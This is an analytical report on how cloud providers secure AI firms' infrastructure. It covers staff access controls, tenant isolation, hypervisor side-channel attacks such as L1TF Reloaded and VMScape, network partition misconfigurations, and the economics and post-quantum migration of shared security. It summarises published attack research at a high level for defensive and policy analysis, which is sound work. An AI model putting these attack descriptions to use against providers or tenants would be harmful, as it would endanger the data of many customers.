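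A tenant on Nitro still has to trust AWS's updates. AWS can replace the entire hypervisor on a running server with almost no effect on the customer, and a new version could in principle add access that the current one lacks. One dishonest employee couldn't do this if code review and signing work as AWS describes. A group of employees might be able to, and AWS as a company could, for instance under a government order.

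Google relies more on approvals. Its staff have no access to customer data by default, and those who need it get temporary permission limited to their task. They must use a trusted device and a physical security key, which a fake login page can't copy, and give a reason such as a support ticket. Google's stated principle is that another person must approve each request, but its detailed list of conditions calls for this only "if required by the tools". Customers can require Google to get their approval first. During an outage, engineers can still access the data without that approval, but the system logs what they do and supported services show the customer a record.

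Microsoft's rules resemble Google's. Its engineers have no standing access to customer content and instead request temporary access. They work from special computers with locked USB ports and connect through monitored gateways, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*. With Customer Lockbox, Microsoft asks the customer to approve requests that involve the customer's data, and a request expires if nobody answers within four days. Microsoft does not ask for approval in emergencies, when it receives a legal demand, or when an engineer comes across data by accident while fixing something else. The customer also has to turn the feature on, and some Azure services don't support it, according to Miller's *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* (2026).

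AWS's design is the strongest of the three on paper, because it has no login that someone could misuse in an emergency. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because AWS's statement covers the hosts of its rented servers, while the Google and Microsoft documents cover many other services, including databases and ready-made AI products, in which the provider's own software has to handle customers' data.

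The best outside evidence on staff access comes from ProPublica, which found that engineers in China helped maintain sensitive US Defense Department systems on Microsoft's cloud for nearly a decade. The engineers weren't allowed to access the systems directly, so they sent commands to "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, who pasted the commands in. Many escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful, and one told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

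Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access and that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. A former Microsoft executive said that audit logs and other safeguards left only minimal risk. ProPublica reported no data theft through the arrangement. Even so, the arrangement met the formal rule about who could touch the system but defeated much of its purpose. Any two-person rule can fail this way if the second person doesn't understand what the first is doing. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned its cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). AWS and Google declined to tell ProPublica whether they also used escorts.

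### Monitoring and incident response

Google collects signals from individual machines, its network and its services, and a response team investigates suspicious signals at any hour. Because each person and program has its own identity, investigators can tell from the logs whether a person or a service opened a file, and can review access by people first. An attempt to read customer data without a valid business reason sets off an alert.

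A security team separate from the engineers then works out whether the access came from an accident, a software fault, a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen login. It can withdraw the person's access, and Google can centrally revoke a machine's identity so that other machines stop communicating with it. The logs help the team establish what the intruder reached. Google also has its own staff attack its systems to test the defenders, but its overview doesn't report how often these attacks succeed.

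Microsoft had more than 350 automated detections in July 2026, up from about 250 the previous November. The number reflects effort, but it would be more informative alongside a count of the attacks those detections missed. Microsoft also aims to keep security logs for two years, which helps when an intruder goes unnoticed for months. In November 2025, only about 72 percent of its services recorded events in the standard format, which would have made it harder to trace an intruder through the rest.

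Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a service's code, permissions and network connections together to find small weaknesses that an attacker could combine. The company's engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of its findings, so few were false alarms, but that figure doesn't show how many weaknesses the system missed. Overall, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three security objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve that have made significant progress.

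### What takes custom hardware

A smaller provider can copy many of these measures without designing a chip. Code review, service identities, automatic key replacement and approval by a second person depend on software and organization, and anyone can buy hardware security modules. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia developed an open-source root of trust named Caliptra, according to Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*. Chip makers can build it into products that any provider can buy.

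Buyers of standard servers can't decide how the parts connect. AWS can hold the main processors in reset because it put its own chip on the main board and wired it to their reset pins. Google designs its own motherboards and places its Titan chip between the memory that stores the startup firmware and the processors that read it. Microsoft has moved its control software off the customer's processor and onto a separate controller, Azure Boost. It also has a custom security module for its servers that keeps keys out of the customer's memory even while the keys are in use. Nvidia and AMD sell network cards with built-in processors that can do part of this job, but the buyer then depends on the vendor for design and repairs.

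The hyperscalers depend on vendors too. An AI server may contain several Nvidia chips, each with firmware that the provider did not write. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains that many of the company's newer machines contain several separate roots of trust instead of one, so its systems have to check more than one part before trusting the whole machine. In 2023, Microsoft and Google helped set up a program in which outside reviewers examine manufacturers' firmware. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which Anthropic uses, and they control more of what has to be checked on machines with those chips.

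## How are customers on shared equipment kept apart?

A root of trust can show that a server runs the provider's software, but tenants choose their own programs, and some tenants may be hostile. How well a provider can keep tenants apart depends largely on how much equipment they share. This table ranks the usual arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What separates tenants | What tenants still share |
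|---|---|---|
| Containers on one operating system | The operating system | The operating system and the whole server |
| Virtual machines on one server | The hypervisor | The hypervisor, processors, memory chips and network cards |
| Bare metal | Separate servers | Networks, storage systems, control plane and building |
| Bare metal on separate networks | Separate servers, switches and cables | Control plane, building, power and cooling |
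| Separate buildings | Walls and distance | Control plane, login systems and the provider's staff |

The ranking assumes the provider has set everything up properly. An up-to-date virtual machine is probably safer than a bare-metal server on a badly configured network.

### Containers and virtual machines

Containers on a server all send their requests to the same *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. The kernel limits which files and programs each container can see. A flaw in the kernel, or in a helper program with similar privileges, can give one customer control of the whole server.

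AI servers need extra helpers of this kind. Before a container that uses Nvidia's chips starts, Nvidia's software runs a program with full privileges on the host. In older versions, that program accepted settings from the container, so a malicious container could make it run an attacker's code. The flaw became public in 2025, and Nvidia has fixed it. When Nanos and colleagues tested for it in 2026, they still escaped from containers at several providers. They were still inside a virtual machine that separated them from other tenants, and they did not try to break out of it.

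A provider can get the same second barrier by putting every container inside its own virtual machine. AWS does this for some of its services with Firecracker, a program that starts a small virtual machine in about an eighth of a second, using as little as 5 megabytes of memory. Because this is so fast and takes so little memory, a provider has little reason to separate ordinary programs with containers alone.

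A hypervisor separates virtual machines mainly by controlling how the processor finds data in memory. Programs refer to memory by address, and an operating system keeps tables that translate those addresses into locations. On a shared server the hypervisor has its own tables, which translate the result again:

program's address → location inside the virtual machine → location in the server's memory chips

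A tenant can change its own operating system's tables but not the hypervisor's. If the hypervisor's tables for tenant A contain no location that belongs to tenant B, A cannot reach B's data through any address it tries.

Processors are harder to divide completely. A server processor has many *cores*, each of which can run programs by itself, and many of these cores can each run two streams of instructions at once. Each core keeps recently used data in *caches*, small stores of very fast memory. Two tenants on the same core can slow each other down through its caches, and one may be able to infer the other's data by measuring the delays. An indirect leak like this is called a *side channel*.

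AWS never lets two customers use a core at the same time. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that a standard virtual machine keeps its cores and memory for as long as it runs on a server. A machine with 16 virtual processors, for example, gets eight whole cores, each running two of the virtual processors. Cheaper "burstable" machines may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears what the previous machine left in the core at each switch. Some smaller machines also share the processor's largest cache, which serves many cores. Customers can avoid sharing the cache by renting a larger machine or a server with no other customers on it.

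### Moving work off the shared server

A flaw in the hypervisor could defeat all of these measures, and many providers depend on the same hypervisor. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, wrote that almost all large clouds other than Azure run on KVM, a hypervisor built into Linux. Wilhelm found a flaw in KVM's code for AMD processors that let a virtual machine take over its host. Developers fixed it in March 2021.

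Wilhelm knew of no earlier public account of a breakout through KVM's own code. Other known breakouts had relied on flaws in programs that work alongside KVM, such as QEMU, which imitates disks and network cards for virtual machines. These programs make good targets because they are complicated and have to process whatever a tenant sends them.

AWS has moved disk and network processing to its Nitro cards, which leaves the hypervisor with little to do besides dividing memory and processors. The hypervisor needs less code, so it has fewer places for flaws. While the cards process one customer's traffic, that data also stays out of the main processors' caches, where another customer might look for traces of it.

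### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Even this smaller hypervisor decides where virtual machines run, moves them between servers and supports features specific to AWS. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that this complexity made it hard to prove the hypervisor correct. AWS therefore wrote the Nitro Isolation Engine, a much simpler program that only keeps virtual machines apart. It released the program in June 2026 on servers with Graviton5, its latest general-purpose processor.

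*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), a note from the AWS team that built the proof, explains that the engine runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that assign memory to virtual machines. The hypervisor still decides which machines to start and how much memory they get, but it can no longer access a customer's data directly. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting on it. If the engine works correctly, a flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor should therefore not expose one customer's memory to another.

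AWS specified what each operation of its isolation engine must do, then used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the code always does it. For example, if a running virtual processor sends a request to switch itself on, the engine must return an "already on" error and change nothing else. The proof covers every possible input, which tests can't do. It also rules out crashes and common memory errors, such as writing past the end of a storage area. The model and proof grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 by the time of the release.

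A program can follow its specification exactly and still leak secrets if the specification allows the leak. The team therefore also proved a property called *noninterference*. Suppose *s* and *t* are two possible states of a server that differ only in data hidden from a certain observer. They look the same to that observer, which can be written *s* ≈ *t*. Noninterference requires that every step the system takes preserves this:

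if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*)

Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines that hold the same public number but different private numbers. If a program sets the public number to 1 only when the private number has a certain value, the public numbers may no longer match after it runs. Someone who sees them could then work out something about the private numbers, so the program fails the test. If every step passes on its own, any sequence of steps passes too. The rule has exceptions for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release. The team separately proved that operations on one virtual machine cannot change another's private data.

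The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on it, say they have completed power management, part of the error handling, and the main operations for managing virtual machines. They still have to cover managing attached devices and the system that signals when a device needs attention. This gap matters because devices can often read and write memory directly.

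The proof also rests on assumptions, which AWS sets out in a 2026 whitepaper. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, an AWS vice president, names two of them. The hardware must work correctly, and so must the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. A side channel caused by a processor flaw would break the first assumption, so the proof cannot rule one out. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Isabelle has already checked the logic, so outside reviewers would be most useful in checking whether the specification and assumptions match the real servers.

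InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) calls this a stronger guarantee than any competing cloud offers, which seems fair for the operations the proof covers. Because Graviton5 is not an AI chip, the engine does not protect the servers where developers train most large models. The engine may still matter to AI firms that run agents on ordinary processors. Meta, for example, has agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its AI agents, which may run code that no person has reviewed.

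### Reading another tenant's memory

Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its caches, where an attacker may be able to detect them through a side channel. Researchers disclosed the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. Complete software fixes would have slowed older processors badly, so providers mostly settled for partial ones. According to VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, many experts still doubted years later that such attacks posed a serious threat outside the laboratory.

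In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested the separation between customers on Google Cloud and AWS. They rented virtual machines through ordinary customer accounts and used one to attack the others. Both providers gave permission, and the researchers used servers with no other customers on them so that they couldn't expose anyone else's data. The providers confirmed that these servers had the same hardware and software as shared ones. Neither told the researchers how its hypervisor worked.

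The attack combined two weaknesses that the industry had known about for years. One was L1TF, a flaw in some older Intel processors that lets a virtual machine read data from its core's innermost cache even when the hypervisor's tables should prevent it. Providers had responded by clearing that cache at certain moments and keeping different customers off the same core. The other was a common pattern in hypervisor code that can make the processor briefly load the wrong data into the cache. This is harmless by itself because nothing passes the data on. By combining the two, an attacker could make the hypervisor load another customer's data into the cache and then use L1TF to read it. Keeping customers on separate cores did not prevent this, because the hypervisor runs on every customer's cores.

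On Google's servers, the researchers obtained the private key of a web server in 25 of 28 attempts. A thief with that key could impersonate the website. The successful attempts took 14.2 hours on average, but one early step could take anywhere from half an hour to three days. The researchers then added other virtual machines that kept the server extremely busy, and all ten further attempts succeeded.

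On AWS, the same attack revealed only some of the hypervisor's own data. Hertogh and colleagues could tell that other virtual machines existed but could not read their contents, because AWS keeps customers' memory out of the range of addresses its hypervisor can use. This is good independent evidence for a protection AWS had described in its own documents, but it is incomplete because they did not check every place where customer data might briefly appear. They also argue that even harmless data about the host can help an attacker exploit a different flaw.

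Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks during the researchers' several months of work, although Google had been watching for some attacks of this type since 2018. The lack of known thefts by this method is therefore weak evidence that none have happened. The researchers counted four of AWS's ten general-purpose Intel machine types, and four of Google's twenty Intel types, that may still run on affected chips.

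Google agreed that the attack was a direct threat to its customers. It paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud program had ever given, and changed the hypervisor on affected servers so that it normally runs without access to sensitive data. AWS's response, *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* (Saidi), stated that the attack did not put customers' data at risk and that customers didn't need to do anything. Both companies installed the researchers' Linux patch, which removes the piece of code the attack used. Similar pieces may remain, because Google searched KVM for them in 2020 and missed this one.

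The attack read roughly one byte per second. That is fast enough to steal a key of a few hundred bytes, but stealing a terabyte of model weights would take more than 30,000 years.

Replacing old processors would stop this attack but not every attack like it. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that affects all of AMD's Zen processors up to the latest generation, Zen 5. They explain, in a passage quoted on Openwall's security mailing list (2025), that the part of the processor that guesses upcoming instructions cannot distinguish the host's programs from a tenant's. A tenant can therefore influence the host's guesses. In a test on an AMD server, a malicious virtual machine read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and obtained disk encryption keys, according to the abstract published by Semiconductor Engineering. The researchers found that clearing stored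 guesses at the right moments prevents the attack and usually reduces speed only slightly.

Customers on a shared server can also disrupt one another's service. Google Cloud's *Google researchers discover 'Reptar,’ a new CPU vulnerability* describes an Intel processor flaw that let one virtual machine crash its server, which would cut off every other customer on it. Google reported the flaw to Intel and installed a fix on its own systems.

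### What AI clusters add

Bare metal removes the hypervisor and other tenants from a customer's server, but tenants still share networks. An AI cluster usually has a *frontend* network, which connects servers to the internet, and a *backend* network, which connects them to one another so that thousands of chips can exchange results while they train a model. Several tenants may use the same switches on both networks.

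On ordinary networks, providers divide the traffic into virtual networks, one or more for each tenant. Many AI clusters use a faster technology, InfiniBand, for the backend network, and it separates tenants with *partition keys*. The network assigns each server to one or more partitions, and two servers can communicate only if they share a partition. With proper configuration, a tenant cannot detect other tenants' servers.

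To protect the partitions, InfiniBand also uses a management key, which stops a tenant's server from changing the settings of network devices, and another key that protects the directory of connected machines. InfiniBand has a default partition that may include every server. If the provider puts a tenant in its own partition but forgets to remove the tenant from the default one, the tenant can still see the others. Nanos and colleagues found this mistake while testing neoclouds. Partition keys don't encrypt traffic, so someone who took control of a switch could presumably read anything that the provider and tenant leave unencrypted.

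Providers often enforce the rules for the frontend network on a card inside each server. Nvidia's BlueField card, which the company includes in its standard design for AI clusters, is a small computer with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Like AWS's Nitro cards, it can apply firewall rules and separate customers' networks without relying on the server's main processors.

This works only if the tenant can't get into the card. Nvidia's default setting gives the server's administrator access to the card, which makes sense in a company's own data center. On rented bare metal, the tenant is usually the administrator and could alter the rules that are supposed to confine tenants. Nvidia offers a "zero-trust" setting that blocks access to the card from the server, but the provider has to turn it on. Nanos and colleagues found at least one rented server with the connection still open.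 AWS avoids the problem by designing its cards to accept no commands from the main board.

Cards also make it harder to clean a server before the next tenant arrives. Anything a tenant hides on the card survives when the provider reinstalls the server's operating system, just as altered firmware on the main board does. Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers reinstall the card's software and firmware between tenants too. A provider that has not automated this work may be tempted to hand over machines without fully cleaning them, especially when customers are waiting for scarce chips.

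### Why large AI firms share buildings but not servers

Sharing a server saves money when each customer needs only part of one. A firm that trains a large model uses every chip in thousands of servers, so sharing them would save it almost nothing, and it would also expose the firm to attacks by other tenants. This helps explain why leading AI developers rent bare metal. Bare metal also suits the provider, which doesn't have to run a hypervisor on those machines.

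A building's power supply, cooling and guards can serve several customers without giving any of them access to another's servers. Sharing the control plane, the software the provider uses to assign servers, change network settings and replace failed machines, carries more risk. A tenant can rarely avoid sharing it, because the provider would have to maintain a separate version for any customer that insisted on its own. Even a firm that rents a whole building often depends on software and staff that also serve the provider's other customers.

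Someone who takes over the provider's control plane may be able to reach a tenant's machines without attacking them from a neighboring server. For model weights on a bare-metal cluster, this is probably a greater danger than the side channels that the Amsterdam researchers used. Confidential computing could reduce a tenant's dependence on the provider, but it doesn't remove it.

Side channels still matter for the rest of an AI firm's systems. The firm may run its login service, databases and code-building tools on ordinary virtual machines, and some of these hold keys to the cluster. These systems need far less computing power than a training run, so the firm could rent dedicated servers for the most sensitive ones at a small fraction of what it spends on AI chips.

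## Why does security cost less per customer at a large provider?

An AI firm that refuses to share servers still shares most of its provider's security program, including the chip designs, the software that checks each machine and the staff who watch for intruders at night. Much of this costs about the same whether it protects one customer or a hundred. A simple formula shows how the cost divides:

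cost per customer = F/n + v

F is the fixed cost of the program, n is the number of customers, and v is the cost each customer adds, such as the work of setting up its accounts and answering its questions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security program costs $500 million a year plus $5 million per customer, and ten AI firms use the same provider. Each firm's share is $500 million / 10 + $5 million, or $55 million a year. A firm that built the same program for itself would pay $505 million.

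In practice, a small firm would buy less security rather than spend $505 million. If it had $55 million and spent $5 million of that on its own accounts and settings, it could build a program one-tenth the size with the rest. Sharing therefore benefits the firm more through better protection than through savings.

The formula is a simplification, since providers include security in their prices rather than billing customers for equal shares of it. An AI firm that rents from a hyperscaler benefits from a security program that many other customers already pay for, including banks, shops and government agencies.

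### ENISA's argument

*Cloud Computing* (Catteddu and Hogben, 2009), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, argued that when providers apply security measures on a larger scale, "the same amount of investment in security buys better protection". Its examples included filtering traffic, repairing software, vetting staff and keeping spare equipment. It also predicted that providers would compete on security, because customers would choose partly by reputation.

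The assessment is based on the judgment of a group of experts and gives no cost figures. Several of them worked for companies with cloud businesses, including Google, Microsoft and IBM. Catteddu and Hogben wrote largely for small and medium-sized firms, so their argument applies better to a young AI company than to OpenAI. They also cautioned that the share of the savings passed on to customers "will obviously vary".

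The main conclusion of ENISA's *Risk Assessment* was that scale is "both a friend and a foe", because a large store of data also attracts attackers. According to the same document, ENISA finished a first review of the assessment in 2012 and kept that conclusion.

### Chips, specialists and spare capacity

Custom security chips are the clearest example of a fixed cost, because the design costs the same however many chips a company makes. Suppose a design costs $100 million and each chip costs $20 to make (invented numbers again). A provider with a million servers pays $120 per server, and one with 10,000 servers pays $10,020. The mathematical proof behind AWS's isolation engine is also a fixed cost, because it would have taken the same amount of work for a single server.

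Outside scrutiny of a design also helps more customers when the design is widely used. Microsoft has published firmware, drivers and other software for the security module in its Azure servers, so a researcher who finds a flaw in that code helps every customer. Smaller providers can get part of this benefit without sharing data centers by using a shared design, such as the open-source root of trust Caliptra.

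Specialist staff are another fixed cost. Catteddu and Hogben observed that a cloud provider can hire experts in particular threats, while a small company can afford only a few generalists. Round-the-clock cover widens this gap, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays. A provider that always wants an expert on firmware, one on encryption and one on network intrusions therefore needs about 15 people, even if it has only a few hundred servers.

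AI may reduce this advantage. In August 2026, more than 100 organizations, including AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*). The signatories argued that AI models can give specialist skills to teams that can't afford to hire specialists. If they are right, F will fall for everyone, and small firms will gain the most.

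Large providers also have the spare capacity to absorb floods of traffic, in which attackers send so many requests that legitimate users can't get through. Suppose ten AI firms each face an occasional flood of 1 terabit per second. If each firm prepares separately, they need 10 terabits per second of spare capacity in total. If attackers rarely hit more than two firms at once, a shared provider can usually protect them all with 2 terabits per second. Catteddu and Hogben added that a provider can move computing power to filtering during an attack and return it afterward, if it has the systems to coordinate this.

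This calculation has the same weakness as the one for availability zones. Its assumption fails if an attacker floods all ten firms at once, or floods the provider's own network. Spare capacity also mainly helps services that face the internet, such as chatbots, and does little for a training cluster on a private network.

### Attack data, repairs and audits

A provider that sees an attack on one customer can learn to recognize it before the attacker tries it on the next. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had added more than 200 detections, which are rules that raise an alarm when software or a user behaves suspiciously. It planned to update Defender, the security product it sells, with the detections that applied to customers. Defender also alerts customers to activity by states and ransomware gangs, and can show which group Microsoft believes is responsible.

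Pooled data helps most against attackers who reuse their methods. If a state develops a new method to attack a single AI firm, the provider has no earlier victims to learn from. The provider also sees less of what happens on bare-metal servers, where the tenant runs its own operating system. Because Microsoft sells its detections as a product, a firm can buy many of them without renting Microsoft's computers.

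Repairs spread in a similar way. When Google changed its hypervisor after the Amsterdam researchers' attack, customers on the affected servers didn't have to do anything. Catteddu and Hogben expected providers to install updates many times faster on a uniform platform than companies could on their own varied machines. Speed has become more important since then. In the first half of 2026, attackers adopted 88 percent of newly published demonstration attacks within 48 hours, according to figures from the security firm CrowdStrike that Riley cites.

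Microsoft invited outside researchers to look for flaws in its cloud and AI products, and they found 180. Microsoft could repair each flaw once, instead of every customer having to repair it separately. But a central repair isn't always quick. Microsoft fixed 73 percent of cloud vulnerabilities within its target time, which it had recently shortened. Releasing updates in waves, as AWS does, also makes some customers wait longer for protection.

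Sharing audits saves money because many customers ask a provider the same questions. By 2009 many cloud providers were "swamped with requests for audits", according to Catteddu and Hogben, who published a standard list of questions so that providers could prepare one set of answers for many customers. If ten customers each sent auditors, the provider's staff would have to explain the same locks and login systems ten times. A shared audit report also gives a small customer the results of an examination it could not afford on its own. The report covers only the provider's part of the system, so the customer still has to examine its own part.

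### Early notice of flaws

Large providers often learn of a flaw before the public does. Someone who finds a serious flaw wants the companies with the most customers at risk to fix it before attackers hear of it. The finder can tell a few companies in confidence, but word would probably leak if thousands knew. A large provider gets this early notice because of its position in the market, and a small firm can't easily buy it.

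On December 2, 2026, the US government urged organizations to replace some widely used encryption methods. Eight companies backed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but no neocloud. The timing suggests that the eight knew the advice was coming, though it doesn't show how much they knew about the reasons for it.

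Neoclouds can narrow the gap by joining Nvidia's early-warning program, but two weeks' notice of a flaw doesn't help a provider if none of its staff have time to test the repair.

### What spending figures measure

Microsoft says that by April 2025 it had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months into its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide effort to improve security. That is about 31,000 years of work. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer per year, it would cost about $6.2 billion, which is more than any neocloud could afford and roughly five months of CoreWeave's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

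The figure is Microsoft's own count, and it covers Windows and office software as well as Azure, so only part of the effort protects rented AI servers. Some of the work also fixed old weaknesses, including some that Microsoft suspects hackers used in 2023. A company that had avoided those weaknesses would have needed fewer engineers and might have been safer.

Staffing figures measure effort, and results can lag far behind. After that work, the initiative had nearly completed five of its 28 objectives and made significant progress on 11. By July 2026, three objectives had reached their targets. Microsoft also reported that 99 percent of employees had completed its basic security and conduct courses, but completion doesn't show that they would recognize an attack.

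A better measure would be the cost of protecting a given amount of computing power to a given standard, but Microsoft's figures don't allow that calculation. The open letter of August 2026 doesn't help either, because, as Riley notes, it came with no spending pledges, deadlines or measurable targets. Spending figures also can't show whether larger providers have fewer successful break-ins. That requires evidence from tests and incidents.

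### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer could. *Post-quantum cryptography* replaces them with problems that should be hard for both kinds of computer. The US standards agency NIST has published standards for it. Every provider and customer has to make this change, so it shows which security work a provider can do once for everyone and which it can't.

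The change became more urgent on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, according to Anthropic (2026). Even so, both firms moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

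The hyperscalers had already brought their schedules forward that year:

- Microsoft did so in the summer, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline*. Its 2029 target dates from then, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft ускоряет внедрение постквантовой криптографии* (2026).
- Google Cloud set a 2027 deadline for dealing with attackers who record traffic now to decrypt it later. Its wider goals ran through 2028, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*.

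The eight-company statement of December 2 gave no date. On December 8, three days after the AI firms' announcement, *Tech giants accelerate post-quantum cryptography rollouts* (Irei, 2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare were also moving up their deadlines.

These dates matter to tenants because an AI firm can change the encryption in its own programs but not in its provider's control plane. If Anthropic finishes in early 2027 and one of its providers finishes in 2029, some systems Anthropic depends on will use the old encryption for two more years. Firms with many providers have to wait for the slowest one or keep their most sensitive work away from it.

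The provider's share of the work of moving to post-quantum cryptography is mostly a fixed cost. It has to choose the new methods, rewrite the code libraries its services share, upgrade its hardware security modules and test the result. Google has worked on this since 2015 and has added the new methods to its core infrastructure and cloud services, according to a Google Cloud post, *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The post recommends "hybrid" encryption, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Once Google builds this into a service, all the service's customers can use it.

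The security work that customers must do themselves is harder to spread. Google Cloud's customers have until 2029 to test their own controls (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud sets 2029 roadmap for quantum-safe shift*). *Post-quantum authentication*, by Randolph, Ahmad and Goodley (2026) at Microsoft, urges organizations to start testing their certificates, the digital documents that machines use to prove their identity. Post-quantum signatures are much longer than current ones, and some older equipment may reject them. The provider can't find that equipment for its customers if the equipment is in their own offices.

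In a December 3 interview, Amazon's security chief CJ Moses similarly told customers not to delay, because such transitions take time (Kelly, 2026, *‘The time to act is now’*). The same day, *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* (Adkins, 2026) repeated Google's advice that organizations will be safer the sooner they switch.

AWS argues in TechTargetジャパン's *「全部把握」が移行を遅らせる？* (2026) that listing every place where a company uses encryption can delay the switch. To reduce the customers' share, it recommends sorting systems by who has to change them and relying on managed services, which the provider runs and updates. In the formula, this moves work from v to F. The advice is sensible, but AWS earns money from managed services, and a customer that uses more of them also has to trust AWS with more of its data.

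The switch to post-quantum encryption may not be the last. According to Kelly, Anthropic reported on November 30 that an AI model had found theoretical flaws in two post-quantum methods. Google Cloud therefore has good reason to recommend "cryptographic agility", which means building systems so that one method can easily replace another. A provider that has done this can make the next change centrally, while a tenant that wrote a particular method into its own programs will have to rewrite them again.

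The cost of post-quantum security could be a problem for neoclouds. The credit-rating firm Moody's warned that this spending will compete with spending on AI (Hale, 2026, *This credit rating giant feared by all countries just issued an alarming warning*). A provider that borrows to buy chips may be tempted to postpone security work that brings in no new customers.

### Costs that do not shrink

Guards are a cost of each site. A gate that needs one guard at all hours takes about five employees, and a provider with 100 such gates needs about 500. If G is the cost of protecting one site and s is the number of sites, the formula becomes:

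cost per customer = (F + s × G)/n + v

If G is $20 million and the other invented numbers stay the same, the ten AI firms each pay $57 million when they share one site. If each firm fills its own site, it pays $75 million, because it no longer splits the cost of guards with the others. Large AI firms increasingly rent whole buildings or campuses, so they share few guards with other customers.

A larger site costs less to guard for each machine inside it. Catteddu and Hogben counted cheaper fences and entry controls, per unit of computing, among the benefits of concentration. This is partly because a site's perimeter grows more slowly than its area. A square site 1 kilometer on each side needs 4 kilometers of fence. A site 2 kilometers on each side has four times the area but needs only 8 kilometers. This saving comes from putting many machines in one place, so a single AI firm with a large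 enough campus can get it without sharing.

Managing each customer's own settings, such as the list of people who may read the model weights, also costs about the same at any provider. A provider can supply better tools and safer defaults, but it can't decide who gets access for a hundred firms at once. AI developers probably cost a provider more to secure than ordinary customers do. If a developer asks for separate networks, specially vetted staff or its own version of the control plane, the provider has to do work that benefits no other customer.

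### When more customers stop helping

The savings shrink quickly as a provider grows. With the original invented numbers, F = $500 million and v = $5 million, they look like this:

| Customers | Share of the fixed cost | Cost each one adds | Total per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $5 million | $505 million |
| 10 | $50 million | $5 million | $55 million |
| 100 | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
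| 1,000 | $0.5 million | $5 million | $5.5 million |

The first nine extra customers save each firm $450 million, the next 90 save each firm another $45 million, and the 900 after that save each firm only $4.5 million more. Adding one customer to n existing ones reduces everyone else's share of the shared cost F by F/(n(n + 1)), which is about $4.5 million when there are ten customers and about $50,000 when there are 100. Once n exceeds F/v, here 100, the individual cost v makes up most of the cost per customer, and better tools for tenants save more than further growth.

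A medium-sized provider could therefore get most of the benefit if it paid for the full program, but it would struggle to raise the money for F. A neocloud with 20 customers would have to charge each of them $30 million for the program in this example. A competitor that skipped half of the program could charge less, and customers can't easily see the difference from outside.

The fixed cost F can rise as a company grows, because the company accumulates old accounts, forgotten machines and products that its security staff have to understand. By April 2025, Microsoft had removed 6.3 million of the accounts it sets up for organizations while clearing out old and unused systems. It centrally tracked 97 percent of the equipment and other assets behind its live services, so its inventory was still incomplete. An AI firm with one new data center would have far less to clean up. A larger provider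 is also a more valuable target, and may have to spend more to stay as safe as before.

The largest AI firms could pay for a program of this size themselves. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, $505 million a year would add a little over 2 percent to its compute bill. At first, though, such a firm would lack experience, attack data from other customers, and finished hardware. Designing a security chip and installing it across a whole fleet takes years, and until then the firm would depend on machines and protections that other companies had designed.

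## Does sharing a provider also mean sharing the damage?

When a shared security program fails, all the customers who rely on it are exposed. An attacker who takes over a shared provider's control plane may be able to steal every tenant's secrets, while one who breaks into an AI firm's own data center can steal only that firm's. Because there is more to steal, a shared provider may also attract more capable attackers.

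Sharing a provider can lower the average risk of a breach and still make a disaster much more likely. Suppose five AI firms run separate data centers, and each has a 10 percent chance of a breach in any year. The expected number of breached firms is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all five firms are breached in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

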